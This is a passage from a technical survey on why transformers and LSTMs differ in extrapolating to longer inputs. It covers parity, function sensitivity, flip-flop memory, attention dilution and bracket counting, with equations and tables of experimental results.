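Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, varied the number of 1s in a parity task while keeping the string length fixed. They trained transformers on 30-bit strings containing between 10 and 20 1s, then tested them on 30-bit strings containing between 1 and 30. Accuracy was 100% for the familiar counts and no better than guessing across the others. At unfamiliar counts, the models tended to give one answer when 1s greatly outnumbered 0s and the other when 0s greatly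 outnumbered 1s. Because parity changes with each additional 1, they were almost always right at one count and almost always wrong at the next.

Liu and colleagues found the same weakness by varying the share of 1s in the test strings. Their transformers lost accuracy as the share moved away from the 50% used in training, while the LSTM remained perfect. On longer strings, the transformers' accuracy dropped sharply and the LSTM's was still perfect. Randomly shifting positions during training, so that the training data covered every position in the test, improved the transformers' accuracy but did not make it perfect. Removing the position encodings had a similar effect. Unfamiliar positions therefore explain part of the failure on parity, and unfamiliar counts of 1s probably explain the rest.

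These experiments do not show exactly what the trained networks compute. Liu and colleagues found some attention patterns that sum evenly over all tokens, as the counting shortcut requires, but they do not claim that training reproduces their mathematical constructions. A second task studied by Anil and colleagues gives further evidence of parallel strategies. A model reads a short program that assigns true or false to a series of variables and must give the value of the last one. Transformers did well on programs with more lines than any in training, as long as the longest chain of dependent assignments was no longer than in training. For these networks, the number of sequential steps mattered more than the number of tokens.

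*How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data for the same number of steps. Among the runs that fitted their training lengths, 12 of 19 LSTMs extrapolated to longer inputs, and none of 19 transformers did. The recurrent design helped, but the other seven LSTMs had not learned a rule that worked beyond the training lengths.

### Functions that depend on every token

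Counting does not by itself explain why training misses the solutions for parity that do work at every length. A measure called sensitivity offers a reason. The sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity at length $n$ is the mean over all strings:

$$
\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x}\,\#\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}
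$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity is $n$, the highest possible value. For majority it grows like $\sqrt n$ and is about 8 at length 100, because a single flip matters only when the 1s and 0s are almost balanced. Checking whether the first and last bits match has a sensitivity of 2. The re-test with accept-or-reject answers fits this order, since its transformers did well on majority and on matching the first and last symbols but poorly on parity.

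Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function is fragile. They move all the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and measure how much the output $T$ changes on average:

$$
S_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\,\bigl(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\bigr)^2
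$$

As $n$ goes to infinity and $\rho$ then goes to zero, this quantity stays above $\mathrm{as}_n/2n$ minus a term that is tiny in wide networks. For parity, $\mathrm{as}_n/2n$ is one half at every length, so even a minute error in the weights spoils the answers once the input is long enough. A model trained to very near a correct parity solution can therefore work at length 40 and fail at some greater length. For majority, $\mathrm{as}_n/2n$ shrinks towards zero, and the theorem implies no such problem.

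An LSTM's gates make it less fragile, because a gate that is almost fully open or closed hardly responds to small changes in its input. In the parity LSTM built by hand earlier, with the constant $K$ set to 20, the forget gate at each 0 is $\sigma(10)$, and a stored 1 keeps 97.8% of its value over 500 zeros. Lowering the 10 by one per cent still leaves 97.5%. The protection is limited, though, since even at $\sigma(10)$ the stored value would fall below one half after about 15,000 zeros.

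Hahn and Rofin tested their prediction by training transformers on inputs of length 4 to 30. On parity, the solutions became steadily more fragile as length increased. On majority and two other functions of low sensitivity, fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed with length. In runs at length 25, fragility rose sharply when the network learned parity. The theorem applies only to very long inputs, and it gives no threshold for how long. It also covers only transformers without causal attention, and it describes the solutions, not how training reaches them.

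In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained LSTMs and transformers on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels, which many different functions could fit equally well. Both architectures learned functions of low sensitivity first. By the time they fitted all the labels, the transformers had learned functions of much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs had.

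This preference helps when only a few tokens matter. In a sparse parity task, the answer is the parity of a few fixed positions, such as 4 out of 40. Transformers learned such functions almost perfectly even when a tenth of the training labels were wrong, while LSTMs memorised the training strings and did poorly on new ones. The LSTM's advantage on parity therefore does not extend to sparse parity.

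Parity is difficult because changing any one input changes the answer, and the same is true of modular sums and permutations. Replacing any one number in a sum modulo 5 with a different one changes the result, and replacing any one permutation in a sequence changes the final arrangement. Hahn and Rofin's theorem covers only strings of bits, but this sensitivity plausibly makes these tasks difficult too, in addition to any limit on depth.

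### The amount of data each architecture needs

Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how well networks reuse what they learn at one length at another. They trained networks on sums modulo $m$, with $m$ from 2 (parity) to 100 and maximum lengths from 5 to 30. They used the three answer formats described earlier: the final answer alone, a scratchpad after the input, and a running sum at each token. For each combination, they searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The search took more than 200,000 runs.

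The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. The table gives the results for parity with lengths drawn evenly from 2 to 20. The last column shows accuracy at length 40 after training on the largest available set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Answer format | Training strings needed | Accuracy at length 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Final answer only | Not learned | 0.00 |
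| Transformer | Scratchpad after the input | 744 | 0.00 |
| Transformer | Running result at each token | 2,000 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Final answer only | 64 | 1.00 |
| LSTM | Scratchpad after the input | 13,400 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Running result at each token | 2 | 1.00 |

Two strings can be enough for the LSTM because the step-by-step rule has only four cases, one for each pair of current parity and next bit, and a single string can contain all four many times. On sums modulo 5, the LSTM needed 80 strings in this format, and the transformer needed 2 million. With a scratchpad, the transformer needed only 1,700 strings.

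The LSTM's success depends heavily on the output format. With a scratchpad, the steps come only after the whole input, so the network must remember every token in order before it can start adding. The task then tests recall as well as state tracking, and the LSTM's accuracy at twice the training length was close to zero for nearly every modulus. When the LSTM gave only the final answer on parity, it was perfect at length 40 after training up to length 20, but near chance at length 60 after training up to length 30. With running results at each token and evenly drawn lengths, it scored at least 0.98 at twice the training length for every modulus up to 100.

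Ebrahimi and colleagues then compared the cost of learning all lengths together with the cost of learning each one separately. Their sharing factor is

$$
\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}
$$

where $N_n^*$ is the number of examples needed to learn length $n$ alone and $N_{\text{joint}}^*$ is the number needed to learn all lengths up to $L$ with a single network. A factor above 1 means that examples of one length help with the others. For sums modulo 5, the LSTM's factor was far above 1 when it gave only the final answer or a running result at each token, and about 1 with a scratchpad. The transformer's factor was about 1 or lower in every format. With a scratchpad it was 0.28, so one transformer for all lengths needed about 3.6 times as many examples as a separate transformer for each length.

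Another of their tests suggests that the transformer carries little over from one length to the next. The researchers presented training examples in order of length, so the network got strings of length 10 only after it had used up the shorter ones. With a scratchpad, the transformer needed 824 strings to learn parity up to length 10. Only 1,020 strings have lengths from 2 to 9, and the researchers kept back up to a fifth of the strings at each length for validation. The transformer therefore seems to have needed nearly every shorter string available, and then a few of length 10, before it could handle length 10. The LSTM with running results needed seven strings in all.

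The zeros at length 40 are weaker evidence than the sharing factor. The main transformer is modelled on GPT-2, a 2019 language model that learns a separate vector for each position, so positions beyond the training range are bound to cause trouble. The sharing factor uses only lengths within the training range, so it avoids this problem. The pattern also held for permutations of five objects and for transformers modelled on the newer Llama 3 and Pythia, which use a different position code. Across the formats, the networks with a high sharing factor were the ones that extrapolated. These are all small networks trained on a single artificial task, so the exact numbers will not carry over to large language models.

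### What scale and scratchpads repair

In 2022, Anil and colleagues ran an early test of scale on LaMDA, a family of Google language models. They trained models with 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity strings of 10 to 21 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40 bits. All the models did well within the training range and failed in much the same way on longer strings. These models are far weaker than current ones, but the result suggests that a larger model trained on the same short examples does not automatically learn the step-by-step rule.

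A scratchpad should help more, because it changes the function the network has to compute. To write the next running parity, a transformer needs only the previous parity and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity of each step does not grow with the length of the input. In their experiments with a scratchpad, the solutions showed little fragility even at lengths around 300.

The LaMDA models trained to write a scratchpad still failed on longer strings. Anil and colleagues first added padding so that the bit needed for each step was always at a familiar distance, which helped but did not solve the problem. They then checked the errors at each step and found that, on longer strings, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which were no different from steps they had learned on shorter strings. They concluded that the models were not attending to the right bit in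 the longer input. A scratchpad makes each update easy but requires the model to locate the next token, which can fail at new lengths.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, measured how quickly this kind of failure sets in. They trained both architectures on state-tracking sequences of up to 20 tokens. The transformer wrote a scratchpad, and the LSTM gave the state at each token. They counted an answer as correct only if every state in it was right.

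| Length | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with scratchpad | 0.99 | 0.983 | 0.868 | 0.527 | 0.24 | 0.088 | 0 |
| LSTM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strict scoring does not explain the fall from 0.99 at length 20 to 0.088 at length 25. If errors are independent, the error rate per step rises from about 0.05% to about 9%. The transformer also had no explicit position code in this test, so new position values did not directly cause the fall.

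Zhang and colleagues found groups of units in the transformer's late layers that each responded to one state, whatever sequence had led to it. The network had therefore learned something close to the correct finite-state machine. Certain attention operations brought in the input token for the current step. If they pick the wrong token on a longer input, the answer will be wrong even though the update rule is right, which would fit the errors that Anil and colleagues saw. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that transformers' errors on one permutation task were mostly copying the wrong item or updating the state incorrectly. Incorrect updates became the main problem at longer lengths in two of three scratchpad formats, while the third format reduced both kinds of error.

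Scratchpads can work on longer inputs when something makes the search easier. Liu and colleagues combined a scratchpad with attention that favours recent tokens, and their transformer then made no errors on parity strings longer than those in training. Anil and colleagues had some success without further training by describing parity to a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model as a series of coin flips and showing it a few short worked examples. The model could then write out solutions of up to 20 steps. When they also trained it on problems that came with such examples, its error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step. Each flip in these examples had its own number, which may have helped the model keep its place.

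The LSTM's lead also depends on what changes between training and testing. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the sequence length the same but changed the mixture of inputs. They divided the possible updates, such as the permutations of five objects, into subsets. Each training sequence used updates from only one subset, while the test sequences mixed updates from all of them. The transformer with a scratchpad handled the mixed sequences perfectly, but the LSTM did not.

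## Remembering one bit across many distractors

Parity is hard partly because every token affects the answer, whereas almost none do in the flip-flop task. The input is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. A write (w) stores its bit, and an ignore (i) comes with a random bit that has no effect. At a read (r), the network must output the most recently stored bit. In the string w1 i0 i1 w0 i1 r, the answer is 0 because the second write replaced the first.

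*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) named the task after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. The same team also studied shortcuts for finite-state machines. They were interested in such a small task because, by a result from algebra, a fixed number of layers of flip-flops can reproduce any finite-state machine that has no modular counters or permutations inside it.

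### Storing the bit and looking it up

An LSTM needs one memory cell to store the bit. Suppose each instruction and its bit form a single token. At a write, the forget gate goes to 0 and the input gate to 1, so the cell takes the new value, +1 for a 1 or −1 for a 0. At any other instruction, the forget gate goes to 1 and the input gate to 0, so the cell keeps its value. On the example string, the cell holds +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, and the read returns 0. In Liu and colleagues' strings, the instruction and the bit are separate tokens, so the network must also remember for one step that it has just read a w.

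A single attention head can look the bit up instead. If every write scores 10 points, and every token also gets points equal to its position so that later tokens score higher, the six tokens score 11, 2, 3, 14, 5 and 6. The softmax then puts 95% of the weight on the second write, which is the right one.

This head fails when a token lies more than ten places after the last write, because that token then scores higher than the write. Dividing the position by the string's length fixes this, but neighbouring writes then get nearly equal scores. To separate them, the head must multiply all its scores by a factor that grows slightly faster than the length. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers with one head each can solve the task this way at any fixed length. The first layer marks the bits that follow a w, and the second finds the latest marked bit.

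### Unfamiliar distances at a familiar length

Both architectures trained on strings of 512 tokens, or 256 instructions, and were tested on strings of the same length with a different mix of instructions. The mix determines the last two columns of the table.

| Strings | Share of ignores | Average writes per string | Chance of no write in 100 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 80% | 26 | 1 in 38,000 |
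| Sparse test | 98% | 3.5 | 37% |
| Dense test | 10% | 115 | Negligible |

Any of the test strings could have occurred in training, but most were extremely unlikely to. Because all the strings are the same length, the main result is about unfamiliar distances and densities rather than longer input.

The LSTM, with one layer and 133,000 parameters, made no errors on either test set in any of 100 runs. The standard transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters and trained on 20 times as many strings. It made no errors on new strings with the training mix, but made occasional errors on both sparse and dense strings. The error rate varied between seeds and even between points in the same run. Liu and colleagues call these errors attention glitches.

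They trained 10,625 transformers, varying the size, position encoding and training method. Some runs made no errors on one of the test sets, but no setting reliably removed the errors unless the training data included the rare kinds of string. The LSTM made no errors, but the test never required it to hold a bit for more than about 500 tokens.

The team also ran a test in which the input did grow. They rewrote the task as sentences about a light switch, with remarks about someone eating fruit as the distractors, and gave it to pretrained language models of up to 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better, but every model became less accurate as the sequences grew. These models date from 2023 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones.

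### Attention dilution

One cause of such errors follows from the softmax. Suppose that the token a head should select scores $g$ points more than each of the other $n-1$ tokens, which all score the same. The common score cancels out, and the weight on the target is

$$
w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}
$$

With $g = 5$, the weight is 0.79 at $n = 40$ and 0.23 at $n = 500$. The target's score has not changed, but 460 more tokens now take a share. Solving for the gap gives

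$$
g = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{w}{1-w}
$$

so keeping the weight constant requires a gap that grows roughly as $\log n$. To stay at 0.79, the gap must rise from 5 to about 7.5 at 500 tokens and 9.9 at 5,000. Once training ends, the weights are fixed. If the token vectors also have bounded size, as Liu and colleagues assume in their proof, the gap has a maximum that no input can exceed. At some length, dilution must therefore set in.

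Dilution is gradual, which helps distinguish it from other failures. In this example, going from 40 tokens to 50 lowers the weight only from 0.79 to 0.75. Dilution can hardly explain why the transformer with a scratchpad was right on state tracking at its longest training length but almost always wrong on sequences five tokens longer.

A diluted weight also does not always produce a wrong answer. If ignored tokens contribute nothing to the average, the output shrinks but keeps its sign, and layer normalisation can restore its size. Older writes are more likely to cause errors because they carry bits of their own. Suppose the latest write's attention score is 3 points higher than that of every older write, which gives it about 20 times the weight of each. If a string has 25 older writes holding random bits, as a typical training string does, they outweigh the latest one about once in 100,000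 strings. With 114 older writes, as in a dense test string, this happens about once in 40. This simple model shows how a head could seem flawless on the training mix and still fail regularly on dense strings, though it does not describe any trained network.

Dilution also changes what the later layers receive. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) proved that if tokens are independent and their values average to zero, the variance of each component of the attention output shrinks to zero as the input grows. This happens because an average over more items varies less from one input to the next. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ on $n$ random tokens without a position code. Going from 40 tokens to 500 would reduce it by a factor of about 3.5. The decline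 was still clear on real sentences, which break the assumptions of the proof.

The layers after attention were trained on outputs with a larger spread, so Li and colleagues tried rescaling the outputs with layer normalisation. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 16 items and tested them on up to 16,384. The order of the items did not matter in either task, which ruled out position codes as a cause of failure. When the task was to find the item with the highest value, the extra normalisation raised average accuracy over 100 runs from 78.0% to 81.0% at 1,024 items and from 20.8% to 22.6% at 16,384. The gains are statistically significant but small. Rescaling makes the output larger, but it cannot separate the target's contribution from that of the distractors.

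### Sharp attention on the wrong write

Liu and colleagues tested whether sharper attention would fix these errors by adding a training penalty for attention that spreads over many tokens. The penalty sharpened attention and cut errors by about a factor of ten, but some errors remained, so dilution is not the whole problem. In one small network, a head put nearly all its weight on an early write instead of the more recent one. This may be because more tokens can attend to early positions than to late ones, so early positions receive more training.

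In a one-layer transformer that encodes position as a steadily rising number, the attention score from token $i$ to token $j$ contains a term $a \cdot i \cdot j$, where $a$ depends on the trained weights. This term can grow with the square of the input length, while the other terms grow at most linearly. As the input gets longer, attention that focuses sharply on one token can therefore pick the wrong one.

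- If $a$ is positive, the newest token eventually scores higher than a distant write, even if it is only a distractor.
- If $a$ is negative, an old write eventually scores higher than a recent one.

Only $a = 0$ works at every length, though a small non-zero value can be harmless within the training range. With $a = 0.0001$, the term gives the newest token 1 point at length 100 and 25 points at length 500. If a write gets 10 points, the head is right at length 100 but confidently wrong at length 500.

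Liu and colleagues saw this kind of drift in a one-layer network trained on strings of 500 tokens. They gave it a string of 834 tokens whose last write came near the beginning. At early positions the network attended to the correct write, but by the end it attended entirely to recent tokens that contained no useful information. They suggest that the position code caused the drift. Both the string's length and the distance back to the last write were new to the network, so this example does not separate their effects.

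### Training data and penalties

Adding the rare sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by far. With an equal mixture of ordinary, sparse and dense strings, 6 of 25 transformers made no detected error on more than 300,000 reads of each rare kind, and the others made far fewer errors than before. This is useful for anyone who can generate such strings, but it removes the need to extrapolate instead of improving extrapolation, because the training data now covers the test distances.

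More training on the original mix reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones, and network size had no consistent effect. Dropout on half of the token embeddings reduced errors on sparse strings by a factor of about 100. Fixed position codes helped most on dense strings. Multiplying all attention scores by the same constant mostly made results worse, which is a reason to try a multiplier that depends on length.

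### Scaling scores with length

Chiang and Cholak, who built the parity transformer by hand, also proposed in 2022 to scale attention scores with the logarithm of the input length. If the multiplier is $s \log n$, the weight on the target becomes

$$
w = \frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg} + n - 1}
$$

As the input grows, the weight approaches 1 if $sg$ is greater than 1 and 0 if $sg$ is less than 1. If we choose $s$ so that the weight at 40 tokens is again 0.79, the weight rises to 0.90 at 500 tokens instead of falling to 0.23.

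Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, found evidence for the logarithm by making the multiplier a learned parameter. A language model with 162 million parameters learned a separate value for every length up to 1,024, and the values closely followed a logarithmic curve. A model trained with the scaling throughout could find a seven-digit number in texts about ten times as long as its training texts, while the standard model failed on all but short texts. Part of that gap may come from a setting of the position code that Nakanishi changed in both models after training, which harmed the standard model even on short texts. Adding the scaling only after training helped much less.

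Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of adding scaling after training in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. They trained a transformer with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens (8K) and applied a mild logarithmic multiplier (1.28 at 128K tokens) only at test time. The table gives exact-match accuracy in per cent, without scaling and then with it.

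| Length | Find one planted item | Find one of several planted items | Follow a chain of variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 99 → 100 | 92 → 98 | 17 → 19 |
| 32K | 75 → 100 | 4 → 97 | 5 → 18 |
| 64K | 1 → 100 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 21 |
| 128K | 0 → 98 | 0 → 48 | 0 → 6 |

Changing only the scores extended this model's range on simple retrieval from about 2 times the training length to 16 times, so dilution was clearly a major obstacle to that task. The change had a much smaller effect on chains of variables, which require several lookups in sequence. The model was right on those only 54% of the time, even at 8K.

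The best multiplier also differs between heads. *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues that a single length-dependent multiplier cannot suit every head. A head that looks up one token needs to keep its attention concentrated on that token, while one that measures the fraction of 1s in a string needs to keep its weights even.

Hu and colleagues also found the wrong-write problem in a larger model. One of their designs, Native Sparse Attention, selects a fixed number of text blocks for each query, so its attention spread out very little as texts grew. Even so, it ranked the block with the planted item first in at least one layer in 29% of cases at 8K and 10% at 64K. Another design with a fixed number of blocks did so in 97% of cases at 8K and 98% at 64K.

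### Removing distractors altogether

The softmax gives every token some weight, however low its score. In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a function that gives exactly zero weight to tokens below a threshold, and they let each head learn how to scale its scores with length. They trained small transformers on 64 tokens to look up values by their keys. At 1,024 times that length, the new design scored 95.3%, while a softmax with logarithmic scaling scored 26.7% and a softmax alone scored 3.0%.

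The ordinary softmax still reached 97.8% at 64 times the training length, so a well-trained head can score the relevant token far enough above the distractors to delay dilution until sequences are very long. Attention with exact zeros but without the learned scaling did worse at the same length, reaching 92.7%. Every version failed at sorting at 8 times the training length, although sparse attention helped at shorter lengths.

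Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) returned to the flip-flop task in *TRA* with a design that addresses both dilution and wrong choices. Each head first discards tokens whose scores are not positive, then measures distance by counting only the tokens that remain. If only writes remain, the latest write is the nearest token, whether 3 or 300 discarded tokens follow it. A learned forget gate then reduces the weight of older writes.

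With four seeds, this transformer answered every read correctly in the ordinary, sparse and dense test strings. Opper and colleagues believe it is the first transformer to solve the benchmark fully. The same network with RoPE, the rotating position code, got every dense string right but only 73% of the sparse ones. Without a position code, it solved almost all the sparse strings but only 0.15% of the dense ones. A dense string counts as solved only if all of its reads, about 115, are correct, so a network that answered 94.5% of reads correctly would score 0.15% if its errors were independent.

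In a test of longer input, models trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols were given sequences of 51 to 500 and had to output the symbol just before or after the first or last occurrence of a trigger symbol. The transformer with RoPE scored about 99% for the first occurrence but only 34% to 38% for the last. The new design scored at least 95% on all four versions. RoPE had difficulty finding the most recent match, which a flip-flop also requires. However, the new design does not provide full state tracking, because its forget gate only weakens old information and cannot combine it with new tokens as parity requires.

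## Counting and matching brackets

Counting needs a memory whose value can grow with the input, whereas the flip-flop task needs one that stays the same until the next write. No finite-state machine has a memory that can grow this way. The standard example is checking whether a string of brackets is balanced, meaning that each opening bracket pairs with a later closing one and no bracket is left over. With one type of bracket, a single counter is enough. It adds 1 at each opening bracket and subtracts 1 at each closing one, and the string is balanced if the count never goes below 0 and ends at 0. For (()()), the count goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. The same counter can check strings of the form $a^nb^n$, in which $n$ a's come before the same number of b's.

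### A memory cell as a counter

Weiss and colleagues showed how one LSTM memory cell can count. If the input gate and the forget gate are both at 1, the cell-state equation becomes

$$
c_t = c_{t-1} + u_t
$$

where the candidate content $u_t$ is +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one. Closing the input gate leaves the count unchanged, and closing both gates resets it to 0.

All these values lie at the ends of the functions' ranges, where a sigmoid or tanh is saturated (almost flat). As in the parity LSTM, the weights therefore have to be large but don't have to be precise.

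The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, has no such counter. A single gate $z$ sets both how much of the old value it keeps and how much new content it adds, so each new value is a weighted average, $z\,h_{t-1} + (1-z)\,\tilde h_t$. Since the new content $\tilde h_t$ lies between −1 and 1, the stored value does too. A GRU can still count in small steps within that range, but a step size that suits the counts in training leaves little room for larger counts.

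Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100. The LSTM was correct up to $n = 256$, and one of its memory entries rose and fell like a counter. The GRU accepted strings with one b too many starting at $n = 39$, well inside the training range.

### How a small leak becomes a wrong count

As in the parity LSTM, a forget gate slightly below 1 lets the stored value leak away. At 0.999, a cell keeps 95% of a value after 50 steps and 37% after 1,000. Suppose that the steps of +1 and −1 are exact and only the forget gate $f$ leaks. After $n$ opening brackets and then $n$ closing ones, the count is

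$$
c_{2n} = -\frac{(1-f^n)^2}{1-f} \approx -n^2(1-f)
$$

instead of 0. The approximation holds while the total leak is small.

With $f = 0.999$ and $n = 25$ (50 tokens), the count is 0.39 before the last closing bracket and −0.61 after it. A network that treats anything below 0.2 as zero therefore correctly handles every string of this kind up to length 50, so the leak causes no errors on the training data. With $n = 500$, the count reaches zero after about 332 closing brackets and ends at −155.

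Nesting depth matters more here than length. A string of 500 separate bracket pairs also has 1,000 tokens, but its final count is only −0.32 because the cell never holds a large value that could leak away.

Unequal steps cause a different error. Weiss and colleagues describe a counter that goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98. Without a leak, its count is too high by 0.01 after each pair, however the brackets are nested, and too high by a whole bracket after 100 pairs. Their own LSTM also drifted upward, so beyond $n = 256$ it rejected $a^nb^n$ and accepted strings with an extra b.

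### Where trained counters fail

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, tested how long a sequence such counters can handle. They trained networks with a single memory cell on 10,000 balanced strings of 2 to 50 tokens. After each token, the network had to indicate which symbols could come next, and a string was scored as correct only if every answer was right.

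The ten LSTMs averaged almost 100% accuracy on strings of 52 to 100 tokens, and the GRUs averaged 92.5%. No LSTM got any of the 100 strings of 1,000 tokens right. The LSTMs' first error came at token 917 on average, and the GRUs' at token 473. A test that stopped at length 500 would have missed most of the LSTMs' failures.

The type of error suggests that the counters leak. When the input was 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most LSTMs failed shortly before the end because their counters had already reached zero. They did better on strings that alternated between shorter runs of opening and closing brackets. El-Naggar and colleagues found few networks with any saturated gates. LSTMs with lower error on short strings tended to fail later, but longer training never produced one that could handle the 1,000-token strings.

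The training range also affects how far an LSTM can count. Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber (2018), in *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages*, varied the range of $n$ for $a^nb^n$ and similar languages with three and four letters. Wider ranges generally led to correct counting on longer strings, and spreading the training lengths evenly worked best. Extra hidden units made the results more stable but did not reliably help the networks count further. Networks trained from ten different seeds reached a similar training error but made their first mistakes at different lengths, so the training error did not show which would count furthest. Given 1,000 a's and 1,000 b's, one network predicted the end of the string three symbols too early. The strict scoring counted this as a failure, although the network still had a working counter.

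Lenient tests can hide a failure to count. In *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), Dave, Giles and colleagues trained LSTMs to accept or reject strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. The correct strings had the form $a^nb^nc^n$, and the researchers chose the incorrect ones in three ways.

| Wrong strings | Trained LSTM, average | LSTM with random recurrent weights, average |
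|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 93.1 |
| A limited number of edits from a correct string | 90.2 | 78.6 |
| Near misses, such as one a too few and one b too many | 74.4 | 74.5 |

The LSTMs in the last column kept their random initial weights, and training adjusted only the final classifier. On near misses, fully trained LSTMs did no better than these on average, although the best of ten seeds reached 87.5%. A score of 99% against random strings is therefore poor evidence that an LSTM is counting.

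Dave and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the output. The classifier receives $\tanh(c_t)$ instead of the count itself, and tanh is nearly flat for large values. The difference between $\tanh(10)$ and $\tanh(11)$ is about 0.000000004, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to represent near 1. This prevents the network from comparing two large counts, though it can still detect when a count is zero.

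### Why training stops short of an exact counter

The shape of the sigmoid is one obstacle. Its slope is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.25 at the midpoint and 0.001 when the gate is 0.999, so the training signal that would push a gate toward 1 weakens as the gate gets closer.

The training objective may also limit how far trained LSTMs can count. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, set the weights of a small LSTM by hand so that it handled $a^nb^n$ correctly for every $n$ up to 1,500. Their best trained LSTM first failed at $n = 73$. Its training strings went up to $n = 21$ and its validation strings up to $n = 71$, so it failed just beyond the lengths used to select it.

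Lan and colleagues then measured the training error for weights close to those of the exact network. The exact network was not at a minimum, so training that started there would move away from it. A finite sample contains accidental regularities, and a network can lower its error by fitting them. Penalizing large weights, the usual remedy, did not make the exact network a minimum either, and it discourages saturation, which needs large weights.

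An alternative penalty did. It counts the bits needed to write the weights as fractions, so 1/10 takes few bits and 1117/50,000 takes many. The minimum description length principle is to minimise the total of these bits and the bits needed to encode the data. Ordinary gradient-based training cannot use this penalty because its value jumps from one fraction to the next instead of varying smoothly.

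Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, confirmed the drift by starting the search from exact solutions. Gradient-based training moved small recurrent networks away from exact counters, whether or not it penalised large weights. An evolutionary search with the description-length penalty kept the error on brackets of one type within 0.1% of the theoretical minimum. The same search with other penalties or none ended 7.5% to 15.1% above it. These figures measure error in the predicted probabilities, so a network can score worse without miscounting. The networks were not LSTMs.

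### Length and nesting depth

With two types of bracket, counting is no longer enough. The string ( [ ) ] has the right number of each symbol but is not balanced, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it. The network has to store which brackets are open and in what order, as a stack does. Ten open brackets of two types can form 1,024 different stacks, and 25 can form about 34 million.

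If the depth never exceeds 10, there are only 2,047 possible stacks, however long the string is, so the task needs only a finite set of states. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) shows theoretically that recurrent networks with fixed numerical precision can generate bracket languages of limited depth.

In *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) used this difference to separate length from depth. They trained LSTMs and transformers on strings of 2 to 50 tokens, once with any depth and once with a depth of at most 10. Each score is the percentage of strings for which every next-symbol prediction was correct, averaged over the five best settings for each network.

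| Depth, in training and test | Test length | LSTM, 2 bracket types | Transformer, 2 types | LSTM, 4 types | Transformer, 4 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 2–50 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| Any | 52–100 | 75.1 | 21.8 | 50.7 | 36.6 |
| At most 10 | 52–100 | 99.6 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 49.3 |
| At most 10 | 102–150 | 96.0 | 36.3 | 87.0 | 5.6 |

The LSTM did worse on longer strings mostly because they were more deeply nested, and its performance barely dropped when the depth was limited. The transformer failed even on long strings of familiar depth. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that it failed because it received position encodings it had not trained on.

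In another test, all strings stayed between 2 and 100 tokens long, but brackets were nested deeper than the training maximum of 15. Both networks got gradually worse, but the transformer did relatively better, which fits its advantage in memory. The LSTM did store the open brackets, though, since simple classifiers could read the ten innermost ones from its hidden state, even on strings longer than those in training.

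An LSTM may handle a long input with shallow nesting more reliably than a shorter one nested more deeply than its training data. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that nesting in natural language is usually shallow, which may help explain why LSTMs handled sentence structure well despite poor results on brackets with unrestricted nesting depth.

### Counting in transformers and newer recurrent models

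Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, gave both architectures a more direct counting task, in which the network outputs the running count at every token. The networks trained on up to 50 items and then had to count from 51 to 100. The number words above 50 and the later positions would both have been new, which would have made the test unfair.

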